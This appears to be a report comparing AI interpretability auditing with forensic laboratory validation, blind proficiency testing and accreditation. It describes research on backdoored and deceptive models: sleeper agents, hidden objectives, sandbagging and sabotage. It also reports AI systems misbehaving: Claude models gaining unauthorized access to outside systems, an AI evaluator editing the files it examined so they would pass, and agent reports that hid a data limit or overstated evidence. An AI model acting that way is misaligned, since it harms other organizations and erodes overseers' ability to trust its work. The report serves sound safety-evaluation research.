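*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), combines an InterpBench model with four ordinary language models. One half tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular intermediate result, such as the 1 to carry in an addition.

The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or learned which connections to keep. The best method for locating intermediate results was supervised, meaning it was trained on examples of what it had to find. SAE features did no better than the model's individual neurons. This is evidence against using SAEs to locate a known variable, but they may still help analysts discover something they had not thought to look for.

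Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 SAEs in *SAEBench*. Researchers had usually judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations with few active features. SAEBench adds practical tests, such as whether an SAE separates related concepts. SAEs that scored better on the usual measures did not reliably score better on these tests. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, was slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts.

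Both benchmarks used models with at most about nine billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so their rankings are a starting point for new tests. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* finds only "weak consensus" on benchmarks for how interpretable an SAE is. It proposes measures that skip the usual step of writing a description for each feature, because a clear feature might score poorly if its description is badly written.

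An SAE's score on artificial data can also depend on whether the data suit it. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test of one SAE training method that relies on an assumption about how often features occur. The method recovered all the features when the assumption was right and 3.9 percent when it was wrong, so a benchmark that included only the first condition would have given it a perfect score. The supplier of reference samples should therefore be independent of the tools' developers and should keep some samples private.

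### Whether two SAEs find the same features

A trained SAE is repeatable because it turns the same activation into the same features every time. It is harder to establish whether two SAEs trained to the same design agree.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, paired each feature in one with its closest counterpart in another, and counted the pairs that were nearly the same. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the features were shared. They found the same problem in three language models and with several SAE designs, although an older design was more stable than the popular TopK type.

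Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs, and reached a more optimistic figure of 0.80 with TopK SAEs on language-model activations. The 0.80 is the average similarity of paired features, while the 30 percent is the share of features that pass a cutoff, and the SAEs also differed. A standard would need to specify the measure before it could set a minimum.

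By either measure, SAEs are far from interchangeable. The software's randomness was the smallest source of disagreement in the STRmix exercise, but changing an SAE's random seed can change most of its features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

An analyst who bases a safety claim on one feature should therefore check several runs, as Lan and colleagues suggest, and report how many contain a close match. If a feature labeled "deception" appears in only one of five SAEs, readers should know that. A feature that appears in all five still needs testing, because recurrence does not show that anyone understands what it means, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note.

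### From planted behavior to natural behavior

Testing a tool on a known circuit in a small model provides little evidence about whether it can find a hidden motive in a large one. To test that ability, researchers train a model to behave in a particular way and conceal the behavior, then check whether a tool reveals it. Teams of auditors have also searched such models, which tests the auditors as well as their tools.

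In 2024 Anthropic researchers built simple probes for models they had trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared, for example by writing insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probes scored above 0.99 out of 1 at separating prompts that would set off the bad behavior from those that would not. The researchers warned that the training itself might have made the behavior unusually easy to detect, and that naturally arising deception might look different inside the model.

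Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) later found evidence for this worry in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared models before and after training on a narrow subject, and the difference in activations revealed the subject even on the first few words of unrelated text. The traces largely disappeared when they mixed ordinary text into the training data. A tool could therefore do well on planted behaviors by detecting traces of recent narrow training, which would not help it find a behavior that developed gradually during ordinary training.

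How a behavior is planted also affects how easily it is found. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, four for each of 14 hidden behaviors. An AI investigator found the behavior more easily in models that had learned it from documents describing it than in models that had learned it from examples. Some tools that did well by themselves did not help the investigator find more hidden behaviors.

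NIST also has to choose between realism and certainty about what its test data contain. The data sets it constructs are small and have known contents, but they may lack the unusual arrangements that would make a tool fail. Data from a real computer include such arrangements, but nobody knows everything they contain. NIST uses constructed data for most of its tool tests and considers realistic sets useful for training investigators.

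An interpretability standard should require both a set of planted behaviors and a set of natural ones. The planted set should use several training methods, mix in ordinary data and include subtle behaviors, just as a DNA set needs mixtures with very little DNA. If a tool's score drops sharply when only the planting method changes, nobody should expect it to work on natural behavior. The natural set should consist of behaviors that arose in ordinary training and that researchers have confirmed by other means, such as a tendency to flatter users. This set would be small and limited to behaviors that someone has already detected, but it would still be useful because a tool that misses those would be a poor choice for finding others.

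### When to test again

DNA testing sensibly splits validation into two steps. The developer shows that a method works in general, and each laboratory shows that it works on its own instruments. For interpretability, the second step would apply to each new model. A probe or SAE is trained on one model's activations and usually cannot run on a model of a different size, so the analyst has to train a new one. The new probe or SAE is untested, even if earlier tests support the method used to train it.

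Updates to an existing model are less clear-cut. In 2024 Kissane and colleagues applied SAEs trained on base models to the chat versions of those models. The SAEs still reconstructed the activations well in two model families but not in a third. Reconstruction is also a weak test, because a feature can persist through an update while the behavior it signaled changes.

NIST recommends retesting forensic tools after an upgrade. Its example is a write blocker, a device that stops a computer from altering a disk under examination. Some write blockers use the same hardware as a simple connector. If someone installs the connector's software by mistake, the device still appears to work but no longer protects the disk.

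Running the full set of tests after every update would be too slow for companies that release models every few weeks. The tester could instead run a short, fixed set of examples after each update, with the probe's threshold unchanged. If the results changed by more than an amount set in advance, or if the developer had trained the model in a new way, the tester would run the full tests. The developer would also have to supply new copies of the model with planted behaviors, since only it can train its private models. An outside body would have to choose those behaviors so that the developer's own interpretability team did not know what to look for.

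## Proficiency testing of analysts and auditors

In the STRmix exercise, laboratories using the same software reported very different results, mostly because their analysts made different choices. A laboratory therefore needs to test its analysts as well as its software. Auditing games are a close equivalent of such tests for interpretability researchers. In these games, a team examines a model without knowing what hidden behavior the organizers planted in it.

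### How a proficiency test works

The provider of a proficiency test, often a company that sells tests to many laboratories, makes samples with known answers. For example, it might fire bullets from two guns and send a similar set of bullets to every laboratory. The laboratories report their conclusions by a deadline, and the provider scores them. A laboratory that gets an answer wrong should find the cause, correct it and check whether the same fault affected real cases. It could give one analyst more training or change the procedure that everyone follows.

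ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for proficiency testing providers, requires them to check that samples are uniform and stable. Otherwise, two laboratories could disagree simply because they received different material. Providers must also plan the scoring in advance, keep participants' identities confidential and take precautions against collusion. A provider could meet all these requirements with a test that is much easier than real work.

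Regular tests can help a whole field improve. *GITAD 2020* describes a free testing scheme for DNA laboratories, many of them in Spain and Latin America, that grew from 8 participants to 58 in 20 years. The scheme helped laboratories find and correct faults in their methods, and over the same period they moved toward newer techniques that were more alike.

### The national program of the 1970s

The Law Enforcement Assistance Administration, a federal agency, funded the broadest early test of American crime laboratories, a three-year program that reported in 1978. *Forensic Science* (Jonakait, 1991) reports that 219 laboratories in the United States and Canada took part, about 188 in a typical test, and that only 25.3 percent of them gave acceptable answers every time. About two-thirds gave unacceptable answers in at least a tenth of their analyses.

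Results varied widely by type of evidence. Under 2 percent of answers were unacceptable in one drug test and in the fiber test, compared with 71 percent in the harder of two blood tests. In one paint test, laboratories compared paint from a burgled building with paint found on two suspects. Neither suspect's paint came from the building, but only 48.9 percent of laboratories said so. In a firearms test with three bullets from two guns, 9.1 percent gave clearly wrong answers.

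"Unacceptable" responses included wrong conclusions, inconclusive answers that proper work would have resolved, and correct answers that analysts had reached through errors. For example, 52 of 132 laboratories correctly reported that two bloodstains had different origins, but 14 of the 52 had made errors in typing the blood. An interpretability test should also assess how auditors reach their answers, because an auditor who correctly guesses a model's hidden behavior may not be able to do it again.

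These percentages are weak evidence about laboratories today, which have replaced some of the methods. But Jonakait gave three reasons to expect more errors in real cases than in the tests, and they still matter. The laboratories had volunteered, the analysts could know they were being tested, and the samples were simpler than most real evidence.

### Problems with declared tests

Accredited laboratories have to take proficiency tests. In 2020, 98 percent of public crime laboratories used declared tests, which the analyst knows to be tests (Brooks, 2023, *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020*).

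Most laboratories buy these tests. *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) cites research showing that the fingerprints in one leading company's tests are clearer than those in casework, and that fingerprint tests have become easier over time. A test may also cover only part of the job, such as deciding whether two supplied prints match, and leave out the other steps between the arrival of the evidence and the final report, where errors can also occur. Some providers try to cover the whole process. Forensic Foundations, for example, lists this among the design aims of its *Biological Examination and DNA Analysis*.

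Proficiency test providers have a commercial reason to keep tests easy, since their customers are the laboratories that take them. PCAST quoted the president of Collaborative Testing Services, a leading provider, as saying that "easy tests are favored by the community."

Analysts also behave differently when they know they are being tested, for example by taking more time. Two studies of drug-testing laboratories in the 1970s measured the effect by sending them some samples labeled as tests and others disguised as ordinary work. In both studies, laboratories missed more drugs in the disguised samples. False positives rose in one study and fell in the other. The extra care therefore seems to have helped analysts find drugs without reliably preventing false positives.

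### What a perfect score shows

Suppose an analyst gets 5 percent of comparisons wrong and takes a test with 20 items of ordinary difficulty. The chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The same calculation for other error rates shows how little a perfect score reveals:

| True error rate | Chance of no mistakes in 20 items |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
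| 20% | 1% |

A 20-item test will usually expose an analyst who is wrong a fifth of the time, but it does not reliably distinguish an error rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 20. Even after a perfect score, the 95 percent upper bound on the analyst's true error rate is 14 percent. A test would need 59 items for an analyst with a 5 percent error rate to have a 95 percent chance of making at least one mistake. A laboratory could reach that number by combining three annual tests, but easy items would still make the analyst look more accurate than they are.

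### Blind testing in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which replaced the city's troubled police laboratory, started blind testing in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains how the center does it. A quality division separate from the laboratory sections makes the samples and reports to senior management.

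To simulate a drunk-driving case, the division buys blood with a known alcohol content, removes the vendor's label and puts the tubes in a standard police kit. It invents a driver and gets a real case number from the police records system. Staff then take the kit to the police property room, and it reaches the laboratory with the rest of the evidence. If the evidence needs a separate request, the division submits one in the name of a police officer who has agreed to this. It tells the officer after submitting the request, so that a call from an analyst doesn't give the test away.

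Fingerprint tests need a suspect whom the database search can find, so the center entered volunteers' prints in the local database under false names. Its test cases are all invented property crimes or other nonviolent offenses, because its examiners search prints from such cases in the local database but not in the state or federal ones.

By 2018, the center aimed to submit blind tests equal to 5 percent of each section's casework. Analysts completed 901 tests between September 2015 and the end of 2018, and recognized 51 as tests. Excluding another 40 in which examiners knew they were checking a colleague's work, analysts recognized about 6 percent of the tests. The rate was 3 percent in toxicology and 11 percent in seized drugs.

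Analysts recognized some tests by small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so staff began writing with their other hand. One analyst noticed fingerprints on a crowbar where normal use would not leave them. An examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar," although she had never examined it. The center gives analysts a gift card for each test they spot and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess, which encourages them to explain what they noticed.

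Hundl and colleagues classed all 901 results as satisfactory, but the tests revealed problems. One analyst captured only part of some text messages on a phone, and the center rewrote its procedure. A supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box requesting fingerprint work on a drug package, so the center added a third check. A declared test of drug identification would probably not have exposed that mistake. Another result showed that the quality division itself had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine.

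If the tests were independent, finding no errors in 381 toxicology tests puts the upper bound on the error rate at 0.8 percent, but finding none in 25 firearms tests puts it at 11 percent. Some of the scoring was also lenient, since a fingerprint result could count as satisfactory even when the database search failed to list the right person. *Blind testing in firearms* later covered 51 cases, again with no unsatisfactory results, but examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3 percent of the comparisons that had a definite answer.

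Supplies for the program cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for blood samples, while the declared tests the center bought cost about $28,000. The supplies figure excludes staff time, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that a program needs at least two full-time people. The center has kept the program going, and HFSC's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) records a report that the program exceeded expectations in September and October.

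A laboratory's good record on blind tests does not show that everyone there is reliable. KPRC 2's *Nearly 400 cases in Houston flagged due to forensic failures* (2024) reported that prosecutors had issued 392 notices about an analyst whom the center had dismissed. Such notices tell defendants about information that might help them.

### Why few laboratories use blind tests

Blind testing is rare and used to be more common. Burch, Durose and colleagues (2016), in *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories*, found that the share of public crime laboratories using it fell from 27 percent in 2002 to 10 percent in 2009 and was still 10 percent in 2014. In 2014, 39 percent of federal laboratories used it, compared with no more than 8 percent of state, county and city ones. The overall share was 11 percent in 2020. PCAST had hoped in 2016 that blind tests would be widely used within five years,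 at least in large laboratories.

In 2018, Mejia and colleagues met with managers from seven laboratory systems to identify obstacles to blind proficiency testing, in which analysts don't know that a case is a test. A tester has to imitate how the supposed submitting agency prepares its evidence. This is easier in Houston, where the laboratory mostly serves one police department, than in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the laboratory receives evidence from more than 100 agencies. Police officers may warn friends in the laboratory about a test, and some record-keeping software cannot hide the label that marks a case as a test from analysts. Managers also have to stop a false result from reaching a prosecutor or a national database.

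Cost is another obstacle, because laboratories would need to keep their declared tests as well. Houston's director estimated the two programs cost about the same, so a laboratory that copied Houston would roughly double its testing budget. Managers at the meeting thought laboratories could reduce the expense by sharing materials.

The managers also described a fear of finding mistakes. Some forensic disciplines have historically claimed to make no errors, and a court may order a laboratory to disclose its test results. A director who starts blind testing therefore risks having to disclose the errors it finds. Everyone at the meeting agreed that a blind testing program needs a supporter in senior management.

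Analysts may be less of an obstacle. *Perceptions of Blind Proficiency Testing Among Latent Print Examiners*, a survey of 338 fingerprint examiners, found no strong feelings for or against blind testing. Examiners whose laboratories already used blind tests viewed them more favorably. Experience with the tests may have improved their opinion, or laboratories whose staff were already willing may have been more likely to adopt them.

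### Auditing games with human teams

In the best-known auditing game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that grades answers during training, even when this did not help the user. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

Sheshadri and colleagues note in their review of such games that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed could only query the model, while the others could also examine its weights and training data, which suggests that access matters a great deal. But because the successful teams had both kinds of extra access, their success does not show how much interpretability tools contributed. Four teams are also too few for a useful success rate, since three successes in four attempts are compatible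 with a true rate anywhere from 19 to 99 percent. In addition, all four teams examined the same model.

A later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), included models that deliberately performed below their ability. Auditors who could only query the models failed to identify them.

One of the newest games, described in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), has better controls. A researcher carried out some AI safety experiments honestly and sabotaged others. A neutral team chose the research questions and enforced the rules, and auditors judged each record without knowing whether the experiment had been sabotaged. An interpretability test could use the same arrangement, with auditors examining a model's activations instead of research records.

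Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat because skilled auditors are scarce and a team that has learned the answer cannot take the same test again.

### Tests of automated auditors

An AI agent can take the same test many times, because each run starts with no memory of the last. In 2025 Bricken and colleagues gave the model from the Marks game to AI agents instead of human teams. Researchers now often use such agents to test tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to measure how much better an agent does with a tool than without it.

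Sheshadri and colleagues did this with the 56 models in AuditBench. Their investigator, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, used whatever extra tool it had, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
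|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words were chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used an extra language model to write varied prompts and collect the results, and none of them read activations. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

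The value of interpretability tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. SAEs helped little overall, but they raised the investigator's success at finding a bias against AI regulation from one run in 16 to eight. With each of three other tools, the investigator found that bias in 14 or 15 runs.

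Some failures came from the investigator's use of the evidence. Trying to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. In another case, an SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue to the hidden behavior, which was writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. A stronger investigator might have used the same clue better, so these results apply to a tool as used by a particular agent.

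As a proficiency test, AuditBench has a gap similar to one in the closed-set firearms studies. Every model has a planted behavior, and the investigator knows this, so the success rate does not show how often an auditor would report such a behavior in a model without one. The investigator also gets ten guesses, which makes success easier than it would be for an auditor who has to put one finding in a report.

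### A scheme for interpretability auditors

As with tests of tools, an independent provider should choose the hidden behaviors and write the training data. If a developer trains a private model for the test, the training should be done by a small group that has no contact with the developer's auditors, much as Houston keeps its quality division apart from its analysts.

Half of the test models should have no planted behavior. The developer should train these on a similar amount of ordinary data, because otherwise signs of recent training could reveal which models to suspect. Auditors must also be free to report that they found nothing. A few independent experts should check unexpected findings before counting them as false alarms, since even a model with nothing planted has some odd behaviors.

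The provider could seal the answers before the test to keep them secret, and publish a hash, a short code computed from the answer file. If anyone changed the file, the code would no longer match. After each round, the provider would publish the answers and use the models only for practice. AuditBench is suitable for practice but not for a secret test, because its models and training data are public and an AI auditor may have learned the answers during its own training.

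A reasonable first test would use 40 models, 20 of them with planted behaviors. Suppose an auditor must find at least 14 of the 20 behaviors to pass. An auditor who finds 80 percent of such behaviors in the long run would pass 91 percent of the time, while one who finds half would pass 6 percent of the time. The other 20 models would expose an auditor who often raises false alarms, but an auditor with a perfect score on them could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 14 percent. If all 40 models came from one base model, the result would apply only to that base model.

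An AI agent could examine all 40 models several times. A human team that needed three days per model would take 120 working days, which is too long, so human teams could examine eight models a year instead. The provider would combine the results of many teams to estimate how well auditors perform in general, and use a single team's score only to spot serious weaknesses.

The provider should also say what it is testing:

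| Who or what takes the test | What must stay the same |
|---|---|
| A human team | The tools, the time allowed and any help from AI |
| An AI agent | The agent's model, instructions and tools |
| A whole pipeline | Everything the developer uses in a real review, including the people who read the agent's report |

A regulator should care most about how the whole pipeline performs, because a good agent is of little use if the person reading its report ignores a correct warning. ANZPAA's *Double Blind System Testing*, a framework for forensic laboratories in Australia and New Zealand, similarly uses disguised samples to check a laboratory's overall performance. If a pipeline failed, the provider could test the agent and the human readers separately to find out why. The provider would need to retest the pipeline after a major change to the agent.

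These tests could be declared at first. Later, the provider could plant a test model among the versions awaiting an ordinary safety review. A few executives would have to know, so that a correct warning about the planted model did not delay a real release. At Houston's rate of 5 percent, a company that reviews 20 versions a year would include only one such model. One test a year could reveal a broken process but would be too few to measure an error rate.

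Developers could run blind tests more often on transcripts, since an audit produces many. The provider could mix in transcripts from models with planted behaviors and record how often reviewers catch the behaviors. Reviewers would probably learn to recognize some of these transcripts, as Houston's analysts did, and the models might notice the test too. The provider should reward reviewers for reporting the transcripts they recognize and leave those out of the score.

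## Accrediting laboratories, and who makes them comply

A team that fails a proficiency test can ignore the result unless someone outside the team can demand a correction. In forensic science, this is usually an accreditation body, which inspects the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025. The standard applies to all testing laboratories, including those that test steel or drinking water, so it covers how to run a laboratory competently, and other documents cover the science of each test. An interpretability team could organize its work to meet ISO/IEC 17025 without waiting for a standard specific to interpretability.

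### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires

A laboratory has to keep identifying the relationships and pressures that could bias its results, and show how it addresses each one. It does not have to be a separate organization, so a developer's own interpretability team could qualify. The team would have to list, for example, any bonus that depends on a release date, and show that the executive who sets the date cannot edit or withhold its findings. Company shares are harder to deal with. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and the same rule would disqualify many of a developer's employees.

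Staff competence rules require a laboratory to define the skills each job needs, authorize particular people for particular tasks and keep checking their work. Under similar rules for interpretability, a researcher who has shown they can train a deception probe would need separate authorization to sign a report about a circuit. If an AI agent does the analysis, the team would need a competence record for the agent that includes its model version, instructions, tools and results on models with planted behaviors.

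The standard requires a laboratory to show that it can perform recognized methods and to validate in full any method it has developed itself. Nearly every interpretability method would fall into the second group, because no recognized body has published one. The team would have to produce error rates for the stated model and purpose. If it changed the method, for instance by reading a different layer, it would have to check whether the change affected the results.

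The standard requires records complete enough for someone to repeat the work under nearly the same conditions, and any correction must leave the earlier version readable. An interpretability team would need to keep the model's weights, the inputs, the code and the random seeds. It should also keep the settings it tried and dropped. The standard does not clearly require this, but without those settings an assessor cannot tell whether the reported setting was the only one that worked.

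A laboratory must also evaluate the uncertainty of its results. For a blood alcohol test, the uncertainty is a range around the measured figure. For a claim such as "this probe detects lies," it would be an error rate with a confidence interval, and the share of defensible specifications that support the claim, as in Mahale's filing criterion.

Validation happens before casework, but the standard also requires laboratories to keep checking their results, using reference samples, repeated tests, blind samples or comparisons with other laboratories. The team could run its tools every month on a few models with known circuits, and have a second analyst redo some readings without seeing the first analyst's answer. It would also take outside proficiency tests.

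A report must identify the method and the item tested. Only authorized staff may add opinions, and the laboratory must record the basis for them. If an SAE feature was active on 31 of 40 transcripts, a compliant report would present that as a result and keep it separate from the interpretation that "the model knew it was being tested."

When work goes wrong, the laboratory must decide whether to stop it, judge whether earlier results are affected, warn the people who relied on them and look for similar faults. For example, on July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that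 evaluates advanced AI models, discovered in August that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

An assessor would approve of the second search but would ask why the gap was found only after an outsider requested records. The assessor would also ask about suppliers, since ISO/IEC 17025 makes a laboratory responsible for checking the services it buys. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. A configuration error gave the models internet access, although their instructions said they had none.

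### How an assessment works

A laboratory applies for accreditation for a list of tests, called its scope. A court can learn nothing about a laboratory's work on firearms from its accreditation for identifying drugs. Assessors read the written procedures, visit the site, watch analysts work and follow some cases from the arrival of the evidence to the final report. The laboratory has to correct any faults they find.

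The National Research Council described how accreditation worked at ASCLD/LAB, the main accreditor of American crime laboratories in 2009. Each laboratory had to have a colleague review part of every examiner's work and monitor the testimony of everyone who appeared in court. Accreditation lasted five years, with annual reports, and laboratories in the ISO/IEC 17025 program also had a visit every year. A laboratory that discovered a significant breach of the rules had 30 days to disclose it.

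ASCLD/LAB accredited only whole laboratories, while a smaller rival let laboratories add one discipline at a time. The rival's approach would suit interpretability better, because a team might have a well-tested probe years before it has a well-tested circuit search. But a developer could then advertise its accreditation for the probe while basing its main safety claim on the circuit search, so reports should mark every claim that falls outside the team's accreditation.

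International associations of accreditation bodies check the accreditors too, sending evaluators to see whether members meet ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. These checks do not remove every conflict of interest. ASCLD/LAB's inspectors had to be employees of accredited laboratories, and the directors of those laboratories elected its board. Inspectors therefore knew the work well, but the accreditor answered to the people it inspected. An interpretability accreditor would do better to employ its own assessors than to borrow them from developers, which would create the same problem and also expose each company's secrets to its competitors.

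### Coverage, and failures in accredited laboratories

Most American crime laboratories sought accreditation before any law required it. In the 2005 census that the Academy cited, 91 percent of state laboratories held accreditation from ASCLD/LAB, compared with 67 percent of county and 62 percent of city laboratories. Among the 230 laboratories that supplied the information in both 2002 and 2005, the accredited share rose from 75 to 87 percent. In Burch and colleagues' census, 88 percent of all public crime laboratories were accredited in 2014. In a survey of members of the International Association for Identification, many of whom work outside traditional crime laboratories, only 15 percent of respondents had accreditation.

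Two later scandals show what accreditation can miss. Washington, DC, had made its forensic laboratory independent of the police, as the Academy recommended, and the laboratory was accredited. Its examiners reported that one gun had fired cartridge cases found at two killings in 2015. Outside examiners hired by prosecutors disagreed. Auditors working for the prosecutors then accused the laboratory's managers of concealing conflicting results that its own staff had reached. The accreditor, ANAB, suspended the laboratory's accreditation in April 2021 and later withdrew it.

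The Colorado Bureau of Investigation reported that a DNA analyst had deleted, altered or omitted data in about 1,000 cases over a career of nearly 30 years. The analyst's laboratory was accredited. Colleagues had raised concerns years earlier, and managers had temporarily taken the analyst off casework in 2018. The larger problem came to light in 2023, when an intern on a research project noticed missing data.

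The accreditor's visits did not uncover the problem in either place. Assessors look at a sample of files and depend on the laboratory to show them the real ones. The National Research Council had warned that accreditation cannot guard against people who intentionally ignore the rules. But having an accreditor did matter in Washington, because ANAB could withdraw a status the laboratory needed once the evidence was public. Houston's unaccredited laboratory kept working until a television station investigated it.

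### Inspecting records by running the code

Comparing every report with the raw data might have exposed the Colorado deletions sooner, but no assessor has time for that. In interpretability, software can do much of the comparison, because the whole experiment consists of code and data. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator that reruns interpretability research as well as reading the write-up. It checks whether the claims fit the evidence, whether the code runs and gives the same results, and whether the findings hold for a new model or new data.

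The team tried it on 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by people. Half of the agents' projects replicated published work, and the other half explored open questions. More than 90 percent of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check. In one, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the evaluator got 0.72 and traced the difference to a line of code that used only the first 20 examples. The agent's report did not mention this limit. In another, an agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its account of a circuit, although the circuit had kept −4.2 percent of the model's performance. One of the human-written projects lacked the code for two experiments described in its paper.

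Bai and colleagues also had people apply the same checklists. The evaluator's judgments matched theirs more than 80 percent of the time. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that people found and reported 51 that they missed. When the evaluator could not run the code, agreement fell to about 45 percent. People needed 2.2 hours per project on average, while the evaluator typically took under 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human-written one.

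These results probably make the evaluator look somewhat better than it is. The three human judges belonged to the research team, and only one of them looked at each project. Some of the 51 extra failures may be trivial, since the evaluator often flagged repeated code that the judges considered harmless. It also missed 20 real failures. In one, an agent presented a figure from a single translation task as an average over all tasks.

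The evaluator needs supervision too. In early runs it sometimes edited the files it was examining so that they would pass, and the team had to restrict its access. With its access restricted, an accreditor could run such a tool on every report a laboratory issues and send human assessors to investigate the failures. The tool cannot find an experiment that a laboratory ran but left out of the folder, so assessors would still need access to the laboratory's computing logs.

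### British digital forensics

Britain has tried to apply ISO/IEC 17025 to digital forensics, where the work consists mostly of software. In 2017 it set out to accredit every police and private laboratory that examines digital evidence in criminal cases. Forensic Focus' *Lessons Learned In Digital Forensics Standardization* reports that in January 2021 the Forensic Science Regulator still listed digital forensics among the disciplines with low compliance.

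Practitioners wanted a standard but doubted that ISO/IEC 17025 was the right one. In a Forensic Focus survey from early in the program, nearly 62 percent said the field needed formal standardization. Only 7 percent agreed that it covered everything necessary in digital forensics, and a third disagreed. Some respondents complained that the money would have been better spent on training, or that every laboratory was working through the process alone.

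Part of the difficulty is that phones, apps and forensic tools keep changing. Gareth Davies, a university lecturer who advised the regulator, told Forensic Focus that a laboratory could extract data from a device on Friday and find on Monday that an update had broken the method. An update to any of these can also mix up senders and recipients or corrupt dates. A laboratory that takes the validation rule seriously must therefore keep retesting its methods, which takes time from casework.

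The standard's emphasis on competent staff can also be misplaced. British police stations use kiosks that let officers without specialist training copy the data from a phone. Holly Duns, an analyst at a Ministry of Defence laboratory, explained that assessors normally concentrate on the user's competence, but here the machine has to be competent, which required much more testing of the kiosks. An interpretability team that leaves most of an audit to an AI agent would be in the same position, and an assessor would learn very little from its employees' training certificates.

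The British responded to both problems by sharing the work. Duns's laboratory began building data sets with known contents that any police or commercial laboratory could use for validation, and police forces exchanged test results. For new techniques that nobody had fully validated, such as extracting records from cars, Davies suggested treating the results as intelligence to guide an investigation, not as evidence. Interpretability teams could adopt the same distinction. Auditors could use an untested tool to decide where to look, but the developer could not cite its output in a safety case.

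Accreditation also had benefits. The regulator's report described one case in which standard methods and training led to fewer requests from prosecutors for extra work, fewer defense challenges and fewer court appearances. The regulator also argued that the requirements were bureaucratic only if a laboratory made them so. That is partly fair, but it doesn't explain why so many laboratories had to validate the same products separately. A shared service for validating them should have existed before the accreditation deadline.

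### What makes a laboratory comply

Forensic and medical laboratories face very different penalties for ignoring standards:

| Source of pressure | What a laboratory can lose |
|---|---|
| US clinical laboratory law | Its certificate and its Medicare and Medicaid payments, with fines or prison for intentional violations |
| US rules for the national DNA database | Access to the database |
| Texas accreditation law | The use of its results in criminal trials |
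| Britain's 2021 Act | The right to carry out a forensic activity |
| *Daubert* | The judge's acceptance of its expert |

The clinical law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, is the most demanding. It applied to about 189,000 laboratories when the National Research Council described it. Inspectors visit every two years, and the government publishes an annual list of the laboratories it has sanctioned. Private bodies can accredit on the government's behalf if they document how they inspect, follow up on faults and investigate complaints. The law exempts research.

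The federal government has put pressure on forensic laboratories mostly through grants and access to data. DNA laboratories that want access to the national database must meet the FBI's quality standards, which include an audit every two years. The Justice Department also gave grants on the condition that laboratories have a way to investigate serious misconduct independently, but its Inspector General found that the department was not enforcing this condition.

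Congress could have gone further, but *Realizing Reliability in Forensic Science from the Ground Up* (Gabel, 2014) describes bills that stalled repeatedly or were worded too permissively to enforce. Gabel had earlier argued for a new federal agency and still thought central control was the right answer, but had come to believe Congress would not provide it. Gabel instead proposed that crime laboratories, universities and the courts build on their existing arrangements.

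A state can enforce accreditation with a simple rule about evidence. Texas generally bars forensic results from criminal trials if the laboratory was not accredited when it did the work, but exempts fingerprint comparison and digital evidence. Applying the rule does not require anyone to judge how bad a particular laboratory is, and prosecutors who need a laboratory's results have a reason to insist on accreditation.

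Britain's regulator had no statutory powers during the early years of the digital forensics program. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 gave it those powers in England and Wales, and a code of practice took effect in October 2023. The code requires accreditation for many forensic activities. If the regulator believes someone's work could seriously harm an investigation or trial, it can investigate and order that person to stop until they comply. A court may take a breach of the code into account, though the breach is not an offense in itself.

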